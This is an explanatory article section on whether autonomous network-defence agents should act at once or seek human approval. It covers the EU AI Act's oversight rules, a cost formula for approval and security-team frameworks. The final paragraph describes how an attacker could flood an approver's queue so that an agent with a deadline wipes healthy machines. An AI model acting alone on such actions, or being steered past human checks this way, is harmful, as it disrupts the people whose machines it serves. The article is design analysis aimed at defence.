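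*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 people who could use an AI assistant in a capture-the-flag contest, where teams solve security puzzles for points rather than defend a network. Four autonomous agents, run on the same challenges, outperformed most of the human teams and came second overall. People had to direct the assistant themselves, while the autonomous agents chose their own prompts and tools. The contest tested skill and speed but not the main risk of letting a defender act alone, because there were no office workers whose machines an agent could interrupt by mistake.

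### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers of "high-risk" AI systems to make human oversight possible. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

These requirements probably won't cover most defender agents. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as electricity or water supply, but under recital 55, components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding. The exemption would also be harder to claim for an agent that could shut down physical equipment as well as block network traffic, because its purpose might no longer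 be purely cybersecurity.

### Acting at once or asking first

The argument for letting agents act without approval is that when an attack spreads in seconds, waiting two minutes for an answer has the same effect as doing nothing. An article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists, proposes that software handle the fast responses while a commander checks that they still serve the mission. The proposal is modelled on a flight-test programme in which a pilot oversees an aircraft's autonomous software and can start or stop individual algorithms during flight.

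Knowing when to step in can be harder for a network supervisor than for a pilot in such a test, who can tell fairly quickly whether the aircraft is flying badly. The supervisor may not learn for hours whether a machine that an agent has just wiped was ever compromised.

The argument for having people approve an agent's actions is that the agents are often wrong. For example, only 45.6% of KEEP's Restore actions were on machines the attacker controlled. On the Swedish test range, people caused far less disruption than the trained policies, but they chose their own actions, so people who only approve an agent's requests may do less well.

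A simple calculation shows when asking first is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the machine is compromised, C the cost of an unnecessary Restore, and D the extra damage that a real intruder does while the agent waits for an answer. If the approver always judges correctly, asking first costs p × D on average, and acting at once costs (1 − p) × C. Approval is therefore better when

D < C × (1 − p) / p

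With KEEP's p of 45.6%, approval is better as long as the delay causes less than about 1.2 times the harm of an unnecessary Restore. If the agent were right 90% of the time, this limit would fall to 0.11 times that harm. Mistakes by the approver also lower the limit: with KEEP's p, it would be about 0.6 times that harm if the approver caught only half of the unnecessary Restores and never rejected a necessary one.

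The answer can therefore differ between actions on the same network. *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) proposes dividing tasks between people and AI by complexity and risk. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* defines four roles for AI agents with different levels of autonomy, and makes overseeing the agents a separate job within the security team.

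A network defence agent could block a suspicious connection at once but ask a human before wiping the machine. The block limits the damage while the agent waits, which gives the approver more time. The designer still has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the agent goes ahead after a deadline, an attacker could trigger many false alerts, fill the approver's queue and get the agent to wipe healthy machines. If the agent waits indefinitely, the same flood of alerts could delay wiping a machine that is actually compromised.
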